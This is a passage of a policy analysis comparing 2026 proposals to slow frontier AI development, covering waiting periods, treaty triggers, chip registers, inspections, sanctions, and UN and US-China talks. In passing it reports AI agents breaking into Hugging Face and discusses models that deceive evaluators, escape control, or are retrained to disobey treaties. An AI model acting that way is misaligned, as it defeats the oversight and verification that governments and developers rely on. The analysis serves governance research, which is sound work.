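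Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI might deceive people or escape control. He now favours slowing down, and believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Rival executives were receptive. Pachocki had written days earlier that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Sam Altman promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities would do nothing about automated research,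 which takes place before release.

Opinions varied more widely outside the companies. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto reported that some people saw the plan as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market flotation, while others thought it was nowhere near enough. He took Amodei's worries at face value but doubted that the slowdown would happen, because the first reactions from Washington and Beijing were hostile.

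### A waiting period with a clear start

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He uses that term for an AI building its successor without human involvement. Under the proposed limit, a developer that trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next frontier models, though safety work would be exempt. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself.

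Unlike the other 2026 proposals, this one has a definite starting event, the completion of a much more capable model, so nobody would have to show that research was 26% or 50% automated. But an agency would have to define "much more capable", or a developer could avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps. The rule would apply again to each new model that qualified, which makes it more like a standing limit on the pace of development than an obligation that lies dormant until triggered.

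Another of the five principles would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he would leave an agency to set the thresholds and gives no values himself. This is the more conventional if-then rule, and it has the same testing problems that Anthropic had with its own policy.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, LessWrong contributors Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of the wait. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the relation stays roughly linear, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by about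 six months, half the shortest time Amodei hoped to gain.

The result depends on the forecasting model's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and it measures only one benefit of the proposal. A guaranteed wait would also give evaluators time to find out whether a model was deceptive before it helped to design its successor, and an agency could extend the wait if they found signs of deception. But the initial wait seems too short to gain a year or two.

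Common Dreams likewise reported that AI safety experts thought the November proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supported mandatory risk assessments and testing but doubted they would have any force unless someone specified who would judge the results and what would happen after a bad one. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, so his answer would show whether he objects to any pause or only to one without China.

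### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues published their account of the danger on 28 September, between Amodei's two essays. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff from two competing laboratories, Pachocki and Clark. They consider it possible that AI will fully automate AI research within a few years, and mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

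They ask governments to obtain the reports described above, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Governments could allow development to continue only if safety measures are adequate, or limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. They could require companies to run certain automated research systems on networks cut off from the internet, and could arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research workloads. Pausing particular workloads is narrower than halting all large training runs, but inspectors would need to know what each workload was for.

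The paper recommends that states share incident reports with each other, agree to report early warning signs, and fund research into verification. It also recommends that they negotiate agreements against destabilising uses of AI and make clear whether they would try to deter another country from rapidly expanding automated research. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, describes the aim as securing agreements to pace progress, if needed, without fear of falling behind.

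The paper is more specific about what governments should build than the employees' letter is. But it does not choose which measurement should activate which restriction, so it offers a set of options rather than a treaty clause. It tells policymakers to weigh the trade-offs when setting a threshold for stricter reporting and auditing, and warns that a government could abuse a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except one it favoured. A trigger based on each company's own figures would be especially open to this abuse, since officials could accept a favoured company's way of counting and reject a rival's.

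## What each proposal would require after a trigger

Chan and colleagues do not specify which measurement should trigger which restriction. A hypothetical case shows how far the treaty drafts fill that gap. In this case, an American AI company reports that AI has doubled the company's rate of progress for six months, and a safety institute confirms it. At the same time, a state outside the treaty begins a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over half the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

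Suppose that each draft in turn is in force, with the United States and China as parties, and that the state outside the treaty has 100,000 H100 chips. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, those chips would finish the training run in about 35 days, so a year after starting it, the state would have had the model for about eleven months.

### The first day

None of the drafts includes a doubled rate of progress as a trigger. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes closest because safety institutes declare its trigger. But they would still have to judge that AI was too close to loss of control or, in the later paper by Scholefield and colleagues, that a particular model posed an unacceptable risk. The company could continue until the institutes made that judgment, and the paper sets no deadline for it.

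Under the global compute cap or PauseAI's treaty, the company could not legally have trained a leading model. Under *A Narrow Path*, a regulator could stop the work at once, because an AI that doubles the pace of research has a major role in it. The Beijing red line would probably allow the work if staff had approved and assisted it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines contains no list of red lines, so it would impose no obligations.

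The draft by Scher and colleagues would require the most on the first day. It already restricts the company's research, so the report would show that the halt had failed. The American government would have to stop and report any training run above the limits. If monitoring showed worrying capabilities, the treaty's technical body could also pause a class of otherwise legal runs.

The outside state's run would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. The draft would then permit parties to act against that state, by force if necessary, but would not oblige any of them to attack. They would have to assist other parties' reasonable measures, or at least not impede them.

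### After a month

By day 30, the outside state would have completed about 86% of its run. Countries in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme could have stopped selling it chips and refused imports that rely on its AI. An embargo would make the data centre harder to expand, but the state would already have the chips for this run.

The safety institutes might have finished testing the American company's model by then. If they found an unacceptable risk, the United States would have to pause that model's development, but the paper has no provision for the outside state.

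In MIRI's draft, an emergency cut in the compute limits made on the first day would lapse on day 30, about five days before the outside run ended, unless the United States and China both approved it.

### After a year

If the company had kept up its doubled pace, it would have made as much progress as it used to make in two years. A treaty member that felt threatened by the outside state's model might want to leave. If it gave notice on the first day, it could leave Finke's agreement after four months and the global compute cap after six. Under MIRI's draft, it would have to wait twelve months and give up its large chip clusters before leaving.

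The provisions Scholefield and colleagues list for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty include no withdrawal clause, so general treaty law would apply. Under the articles Finke quotes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw from such a treaty only if all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state may also invoke an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances if it radically changes what the treaty still requires. Finke thinks a likely example is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A training run by a non-member could therefore give members a legal argument for leaving the treaty, which does nothing to stop such a run.

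### The terms side by side

| Proposal | Trigger | Who declares it | Obligation | Verification | Enforcement | Exit | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, essay | AI too close to loss of control | Safety institutes | Halt potentially unsafe training | Left to the later paper | National governments | Risk below a numerical limit | Treaty |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, paper | A model poses an unacceptable risk | Safety institutes | Pause that model | Audits, chip tracking, inspections | National governments, no sanctions listed | None stated | Treaty |
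| Global compute cap | None, a standing limit | Nobody needs to | No AI above 10²⁴ FLOP | Declarations of large chip concentrations | Left largely to a future agency | Agency finds it can build advanced AI safely | Treaty |
| Certification scheme | None, a standing licence rule | Nobody needs to | License large training runs | International body checks national regulators | Trade restrictions | Developer obtains a licence | Certification body, with or without a treaty |
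| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | Risk passes a "tolerable" or "unacceptable" level | To be negotiated | Joint laboratory only, then nobody | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | Adequate safety and control mechanisms | Framework convention |
| Beijing red lines | None, standing bans | Nobody needs to | Do not build systems that cross a line | Developers' evidence, international audits | Loss of market access | None | Scientists' statement |
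| *A Narrow Path* | None, standing bans | Nobody needs to | Keep AI out of major roles in improving AI | Licences, checks by cloud companies | Stopped runs, lost licences, prosecution | A later phase, with no test for when it begins | National laws and a treaty |
| MIRI's draft | None, a standing limit | Nobody needs to | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, restricted research | Chip register, inspectors, whistleblowers | Sanctions, then cyber or military action | None in the articles | Treaty |
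| Five-year agreement | None, a standing limit | Nobody needs to | Keep training below a compute limit | Assumed, not designed | Mainly reputation | Conditions set later, or expiry | Treaty |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | A developer trains a much more capable model | Left to legislation | Wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build successors | Outside evaluators | Left to legislation | The wait ends unless an agency extends it | National law |

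### How inspectors would check

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, defines verification as showing one party that another is following agreed rules. Ideally, both sides' most important secrets would remain secure.

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would begin by counting chips. Each government would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, listing the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. Governments would update the register every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days in advance. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, which would make it harder to pass off working chips as scrap.

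Authorities could start such a register today from sales records, but these have gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for the outside state's run. Exporters can screen buyers by checking public company filings, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, but these checks do not track the chips after the sale.

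Finding the outside state's data centre would be easier. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites could detect the power lines and waste heat. Inspectors would probably have to go in to find out what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres. As an alternative, it discusses having chips prove their location remotely.

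Permanent inspectors have a precedent in arms control. For thirteen years under the 1987 INF treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, as Uppsala University (2026) recounts. Neither group could enter the factories, but any missile had to leave through the gate they were watching. Gate inspections would miss a trained model sent out of a data centre over a cable, and inspectors outside could measure only such things as power use, heat and network traffic.

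MIRI's draft lists inspectors and tamper-proof cameras inside data centres among its monitoring methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, so monitoring on this scale is practical. The draft would also allow at most 20 challenge inspections of suspicious sites a year in any one country, and the inspected government would have to approve the inspectors.

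Once inside, inspectors would have to establish what the chips were computing. Combining the methods in MIRI's draft with the Oxford group's proposals, a check might go as follows:

1. The operator declares which programs run on which chips.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements of power, heat and network traffic.
3. They choose a sample of the declared work and rerun it on computers that both sides trust.
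4. If the results differ, they investigate.
5. If they still cannot rule out forbidden training, the operator must switch off the chips.

Inspectors could check a training run by rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the declared work instead of the whole run. If an operator had falsified 5% of that work, rerunning 60 pieces would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of exposing at least one false piece. Sampling would not reveal work on undeclared chips, so it depends on a complete register of chips.

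Much of the equipment for the third step does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says one workable scheme would need special verification hardware in data centres and a data centre that both sides had verified and that could run the checks without revealing private data. The group thinks governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

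A cruder method, which works with existing equipment, is to connect chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model (inference) does. Slow cables could therefore prevent large-scale training while letting a data centre keep serving customers.

Slow cables might not stop the American company in this case, because much of its speed-up came from using finished models to do research. Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to check that an existing AI is not doing dangerous research than to check that nobody is training a new one. In March 2026, MIRI suggested that AI could classify workloads without leaking sensitive data, but also reported that AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

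*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building AI agents that refuse actions that would breach a treaty. Such an agent could decline to help with a banned training run, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the company was using that agent. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy, and the company in this case is private.

Whistleblowers could report violations that instruments don't detect, and governments could set up reporting channels now. MIRI's draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and their families from retaliation, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation. The treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further than MIRI's draft in monitoring researchers, since it would let officials track their whereabouts as well as their jobs. Researchers might be less willing to confide in an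 agency that was also monitoring them.

The most ambitious method is shared control, in which each side can halt the other's computing by withholding a digital key. Chips might, for example, need a new licence from both Washington and Beijing every month and stop working if either refused. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure controls would take two to five years to develop. Producing new chips with these controls might take another four years, although Scher and colleagues hope that governments could retrofit existing chips in one or two. Shared control is therefore roughly three to nine years away if serious work starts now.

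*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong, argues that rivals are unlikely ever to agree on such chips but can agree to physical inspections. It says the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design both could trust, because each feared the other's spies would tamper with it. Shared control would also have no effect on the outside state unless that state had bought chips with the locks already in them.

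### From reports to air strikes

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the mildest enforcement. Its paper version relies on audits and reports to expose a breach, and leaves each government to stop its own companies. This might stop a careless company, but not one whose government wanted it to continue.

Trade restrictions are better supported by evidence. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that treaties were more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. Trade restrictions could give the outside state a reason to join, but they are unlikely to persuade it to abandon a training run it expects to finish in five weeks.

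Finke's agreement relies mainly on reputation, which matters less to a state that never signed. If members left to stay ahead of such a state, the four-month notice period would prevent them from resuming training until about three months after it had finished its training run. A notice period shorter than the fastest plausible training run would avoid this gap, but it would also let any member leave almost at will.

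Under MIRI's draft, a member government must acknowledge another member's complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the run had taken place in a member state, it would have reached 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those five days, 43 times the limit. The Executive Council could then demand that the state give up AI hardware, or recommend sanctions or force.

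Members could first impose sanctions on an outside state, then escalate to cyberattacks or air strikes. This training run would be large enough to take 35 days, which leaves some time for negotiation. But the state could save copies of the unfinished model during training, so bombing the data centre in the fifth week might not destroy the model.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as precedents. They add that precedents in general show such measures are possible, not that they would succeed against AI. Centrifuges are also harder to replace than AI model files, which can be copied.

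### If the alarm is false

Auditors might later find that the company had doubled its computing power and that AI had contributed little to the faster progress. By then, under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the company might already have paused a harmless model. The institutes could presumably reverse their finding, but the paper does not explain how, or who would compensate the company.

False alarms could be frequent. If an institute tested ten developers four times a year and 5% of its tests wrongly raised the alarm, there would be two false alarms a year. Requiring a second institute with the same error rate to agree would reduce this to one in ten years, but only if their errors were independent. Two institutes that relied on the same misleading company data would probably make the same mistake.

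A false alarm would not change the standing limits, which never depended on the alarm. But governments could also mistake the outside state's data centre for one doing a training run when it was running an old model for customers, since both use much the same power and produce much the same heat. MIRI's draft allows force on "credible evidence", so members could bomb a legitimate business. The Executive Council could punish the attacker afterwards, but the articles on disputes and protective actions provide no compensation. The outside state could not file a complaint, because only members can.

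While the evidence is uncertain, governments should prefer measures they can undo. They can renew a chip's licence after withholding it, but the kill switches that MIRI suggests as an option would disable chips permanently.

### If the weights are already out

Suppose instead that the alarm is correct, but the company published its model's weights a week earlier. Pausing the company would not stop anyone who had downloaded them. The outside state could start using the model as a researcher without waiting for its own training run to finish. If the company had trained the model to obey a treaty, anyone with the weights could retrain it to disobey.

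MIRI's proposal would limit further training of the published model to 10²³ FLOP. But people could own sixteen H100s without monitoring, and those chips would perform that much computation in about 73 days.

People with a copy of the model might not need to modify it to avoid inspection. A cluster of sixteen H100s, which no inspector would visit, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it could run there. One such cluster could run only a few AI researchers at a time, but many owners could each have one. To stop them, governments would have to monitor much smaller computers or ban possession of the model, as the global compute cap would. Either would be very hard to enforce against people who had already made copies.

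A treaty triggered by automated research would therefore need to restrict the release of weights before its main trigger was met. Once tests suggested that a model might substantially speed up AI research, the treaty could forbid the developer to publish its weights, and leave the decision about a wider halt until the institutes had confirmed the effect. If the tests were wrong, the developer could still publish the weights later.

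## The response of the United Nations

None of these drafts has become a treaty, and some of their supporters hope the United Nations will change that. PauseAI wants every UN member to sign its text, and the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines hoped for a General Assembly resolution. In 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for much of the testing and oversight that a conditional treaty would need, but he did not ask for a trigger.

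### What the UN can do with a draft treaty

The Secretary-General can urge governments to act and bring a danger to the Security Council's attention, but cannot order a state to do anything.

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, can recommend policies, set up expert bodies and open treaty negotiations. It decides by majority, so no single country can block a decision, but any resulting treaty binds only the states that join it. In 2017, negotiations opened by the Assembly produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would be similarly weak, since it would mainly restrict countries that are not close to building superintelligence.

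The Security Council can bind every UN member if it finds a threat to international peace. In 2004 it used this power to require all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. In principle it could also order a halt to large training runs, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its decisions. If a treaty relied on the Council to declare that its trigger had been met, either of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, could block the declaration.

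The Security Council once created a trigger that a veto could not block. Under Resolution 2231 of 2015, any party to the nuclear deal with Iran could report serious non-compliance. Earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed the result. An AI resolution could work the same way, with a finding by safety institutes leading to a halt unless the Council voted to prevent it. But the United States and China would first have to let the resolution pass, knowing that any permanent member could later veto an attempt to prevent the halt.

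### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts were in place by February 2026, as Guterres announced in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. The Panel gives governments summaries of research on AI's benefits and risks, but its mandate does not include prescribing policy. It could report that models were close to a dangerous capability, but it could not recommend halting them.

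In June 2026 the Panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), a page from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. In November the Panel published a brief on helping countries to test AI in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them. An institute that tests only in English may miss dangerous behaviour in other languages, which matters for any treaty that relies on model tests. UN officials publicised these findings as warnings and advice about testing, and did not mention any red line or trigger among them.

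The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and cannot impose rules. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, Guterres presented it as the policy pillar of a system that also includes science and help for poorer countries. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, included many governments that the earlier AI summits had left out. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never before joined an international discussion of AI.

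Outsiders had hoped the Dialogue would produce something more definite. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from NYU CIC, a research centre at New York University, suggested a common framework for testing frontier models, with thresholds for disclosure. A threshold that obliged developers to reveal what they knew about a model would work much like an if-then commitment. The July meeting evidently did not settle common approaches to testing, since Guterres was still asking states in November to start discussing them. The Global Call's organisers had hoped the meeting would produce a list of red lines, but at the end of July they were still looking to the General Assembly in September for one.

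Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped to negotiate the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had resisted talk of AI safety during the negotiations. They suspected that it would be used to deny them AI, as they felt the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had denied them nuclear technology. Dwan now sees growing agreement on discussing safety, but considers it very new. Treaties that track or restrict chips would probably revive the suspicion. An obligation that stayed dormant until someone declared that its trigger had been met might cause less suspicion, because countries could keep using and building AI until then.

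### Pacing at the General Assembly and Security Council

AI was a leading subject when the General Assembly opened its session in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 16 September Guterres warned that the world could not afford a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives a short account of the following week's events and includes a statement in response from Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head.

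On 21 September the Scientific Panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Their declaration appears to be the initiative mentioned earlier, which suggested an institution to convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Crossing a threshold would be a trigger, but it would oblige governments only to meet. The Assembly as a whole had not adopted the proposal.

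Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address the next day, but the phrase does not specify a speed. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the Security Council heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

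The institute's headline overstates the events it describes. They concerned pacing and human control, but neither the Assembly nor the Council demanded a stop to superintelligence. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but thought them insufficient. He wanted every country to license AI developers immediately and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement.

### What Guterres asked for in November

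On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 participants. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Guterres asked states to draw up a framework within a year that includes all countries, rests on shared principles and has independent, credible oversight. The UN's own report, reproduced in allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quotes him asking states only to "begin discussions" on such a framework, which a government could do simply by joining talks.

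The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures. Guterres asked for compatible national approaches, with comparable assessments and common terms, rather than one set of rules for everyone, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

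None of these elements would begin or end when a stated condition is met. The Secretary-General came closest to a conditional proposal when he said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, ways to verify risks and "the safeguards those risks demand". Drafters could base an if-then rule on either remark, but they would have to write most of it themselves.

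| Part of a conditional clause | What Guterres's request supplies |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A principle that control must keep up with capability, with no measure of either |
| Declaring body | Independent oversight, with no stated power to make a binding finding |
| Activated obligation | Safeguards in proportion to the risk, not yet specified |
| Verification | Common testing, transparency and independent evaluation |
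| Exit condition | None |

The request is therefore most useful for verification, because it could give safety institutes the common tests that a trigger depends on. Many countries also lack the staff to test models or respond to incidents. Rich countries have about 500 incident response teams and the poorest have six, according to figures from the UN's technology envoy in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*.

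Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, supported something closer to a dormant obligation. When an interviewer asked about a "kill switch" with which her government could cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she agreed that it should have one and said it had to be a condition of sale. A small country could put this in a contract without waiting for a treaty, but the switch would protect only its own users and would not stop the developer from continuing to train models.

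Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the summit's closing text as a political appeal without firm funding and reported that it was unclear which governments would endorse it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework for eleven of its twelve months. UN members had not yet chosen a successor when Guterres spoke.

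### The autonomous weapons talks

Two days before the Bridgetown summit, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons had shown how slowly the UN can move towards binding rules on AI. These weapons can choose and attack targets without a human decision. A UN human rights investigator raised the issue in 2013, and talks began the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts especially inhumane weapons.

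In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons (United Nations, 2025), but did not specify what kind of instrument. The same year, Guterres and the head of the Red Cross urged states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026 (UNODA, *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*). The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026.

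In October, 163 states, or 84% of the UN's members, voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on rules for these weapons. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

The Geneva conference opened on 16 November. Seven countries proposed to begin negotiations, and about 100 supported binding rules. But the conference decides by consensus, so a minority could block the proposal. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) relays reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the EU. Delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In the final hours, supporters of a treaty softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

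Negotiators announced that states would "elaborate" an instrument and that experts would report back in 2028. The 2023 mandate had covered only the elements of an instrument. The new decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

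The same delay would do more damage to an AI treaty based on a compute limit. If efficiency triples every year, as assumed earlier, two more years of talks would make the proposed limit nine times looser.

### Where the comparison fails

An agreement on frontier AI may be more likely than the Geneva result suggests. In Geneva 128 parties had to agree, while a first agreement on frontier AI might need only the United States and China. An autonomous weapon is meant to harm an enemy, but an AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it, so even a leading power has a selfish reason to accept limits. Large training runs would also be easier to inspect than autonomous weapons, because they need data centres that satellites can find, whereas a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

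Another difference is what states would have to give up. Activists say that armies have already used some drones that can strike independently, so a ban would make states give up a weapon already in use. A dormant obligation would not require that kind of sacrifice, though standing limits such as MIRI's would.

The comparison with the weapons talks in Geneva is too optimistic in one respect. States that want to ban a weapon can abandon a forum that works by consensus and sign a treaty without the great powers, as they did with landmines in the 1990s. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, argued that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum. The landmine treaty reduced the use of landmines in many countries even without the United States, Russia and China, but a halt to superintelligence without the United States and China would not cover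 most of the relevant companies. The more those governments see frontier AI as a military asset, the more closely talks about it are likely to resemble the ones in Geneva.

### Red lines at the Global Call's deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on red lines. UN bodies have formally considered one of its example bans, on autonomous weapons, in the October resolution and at the Geneva conference. Neither adopted a ban, and the talks began more than a decade before the campaign. UNESCO's recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance also predates the campaign and does not bind states. Guterres announced a pledge on children's safety, another of the campaign's concerns, according to 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*.

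UN bodies have done less about the red lines on self-replication and on systems that people cannot shut down. Yoshua Bengio's 2025 briefing to the Security Council and the UN human rights chief's endorsement a year later do not commit any UN body to act. Reports of the main UN meetings on AI in the second half of 2026 mention neither a decision to adopt such a red line nor a draft text under negotiation. A committee may have discussed one without attracting attention, and the General Assembly could still vote before the year ends. A resolution in December would at most recommend a ban or start negotiations, short of the working rules the campaign wanted by then.

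## The response of national governments and legislators

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, and the British government wanted an international agreement on safeguards. Some British and American legislators wanted to ban superintelligence at home and then worldwide. None of them had endorsed a conditional treaty.

| | Talks with other governments | Domestic ban on superintelligence | Treaty that restricts development |
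|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Yes, with China | No | No |
| Chinese government | Yes, with the United States and through the UN | No proposal reported | No proposal reported |
| UK government | Yes, through the G20 | No | An agreement on safeguards, not a ban |
| Supporters of the UK bill | Yes | Yes | Yes, a worldwide ban |
| Sponsors of the US bill | Yes | Yes | Yes, to prevent superintelligence abroad |

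### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. He repeated the point in November at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, where he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", the US broadcaster VOA reported. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licences for new models but includes measures against national security risks, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

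Three days after Trump's UN speech, the White House nevertheless announced an AI agreement with China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Trump's summit with Xi Jinping produced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet next by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue is not specifically about AI that surpasses humans.

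Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement mentioned the understanding. The lack of a text matters because Bessent first described the scope as "any military decisions" and later as any "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

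| Part of a conditional clause | Dialogue | Incident channel | Military understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | A serious AI incident, not yet defined | None, a standing rule |
| Declaring body | None | Presumably either government | None |
| Activated obligation | None, beyond meeting | Not settled | None, but humans must always be involved |
| Verification | None announced | None announced | None announced |
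| Exit condition | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Only the incident channel depends on an event. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Cold War agreements are a model for settling both questions. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar promise about AI systems that escape their developers' control would be a dormant obligation, though it would require governments only to report, not to halt anything.

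Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting contained no promise to slow AI development. He said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, American sales records will cover less of its computing power, and a chip register like the one in MIRI's draft will depend more on Chinese cooperation.

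### China's own statements

China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded coolly to Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). He may have meant Amodei's wish to keep restricting China's access to chips. His remark leaves open whether China would consider a slowdown on other terms.

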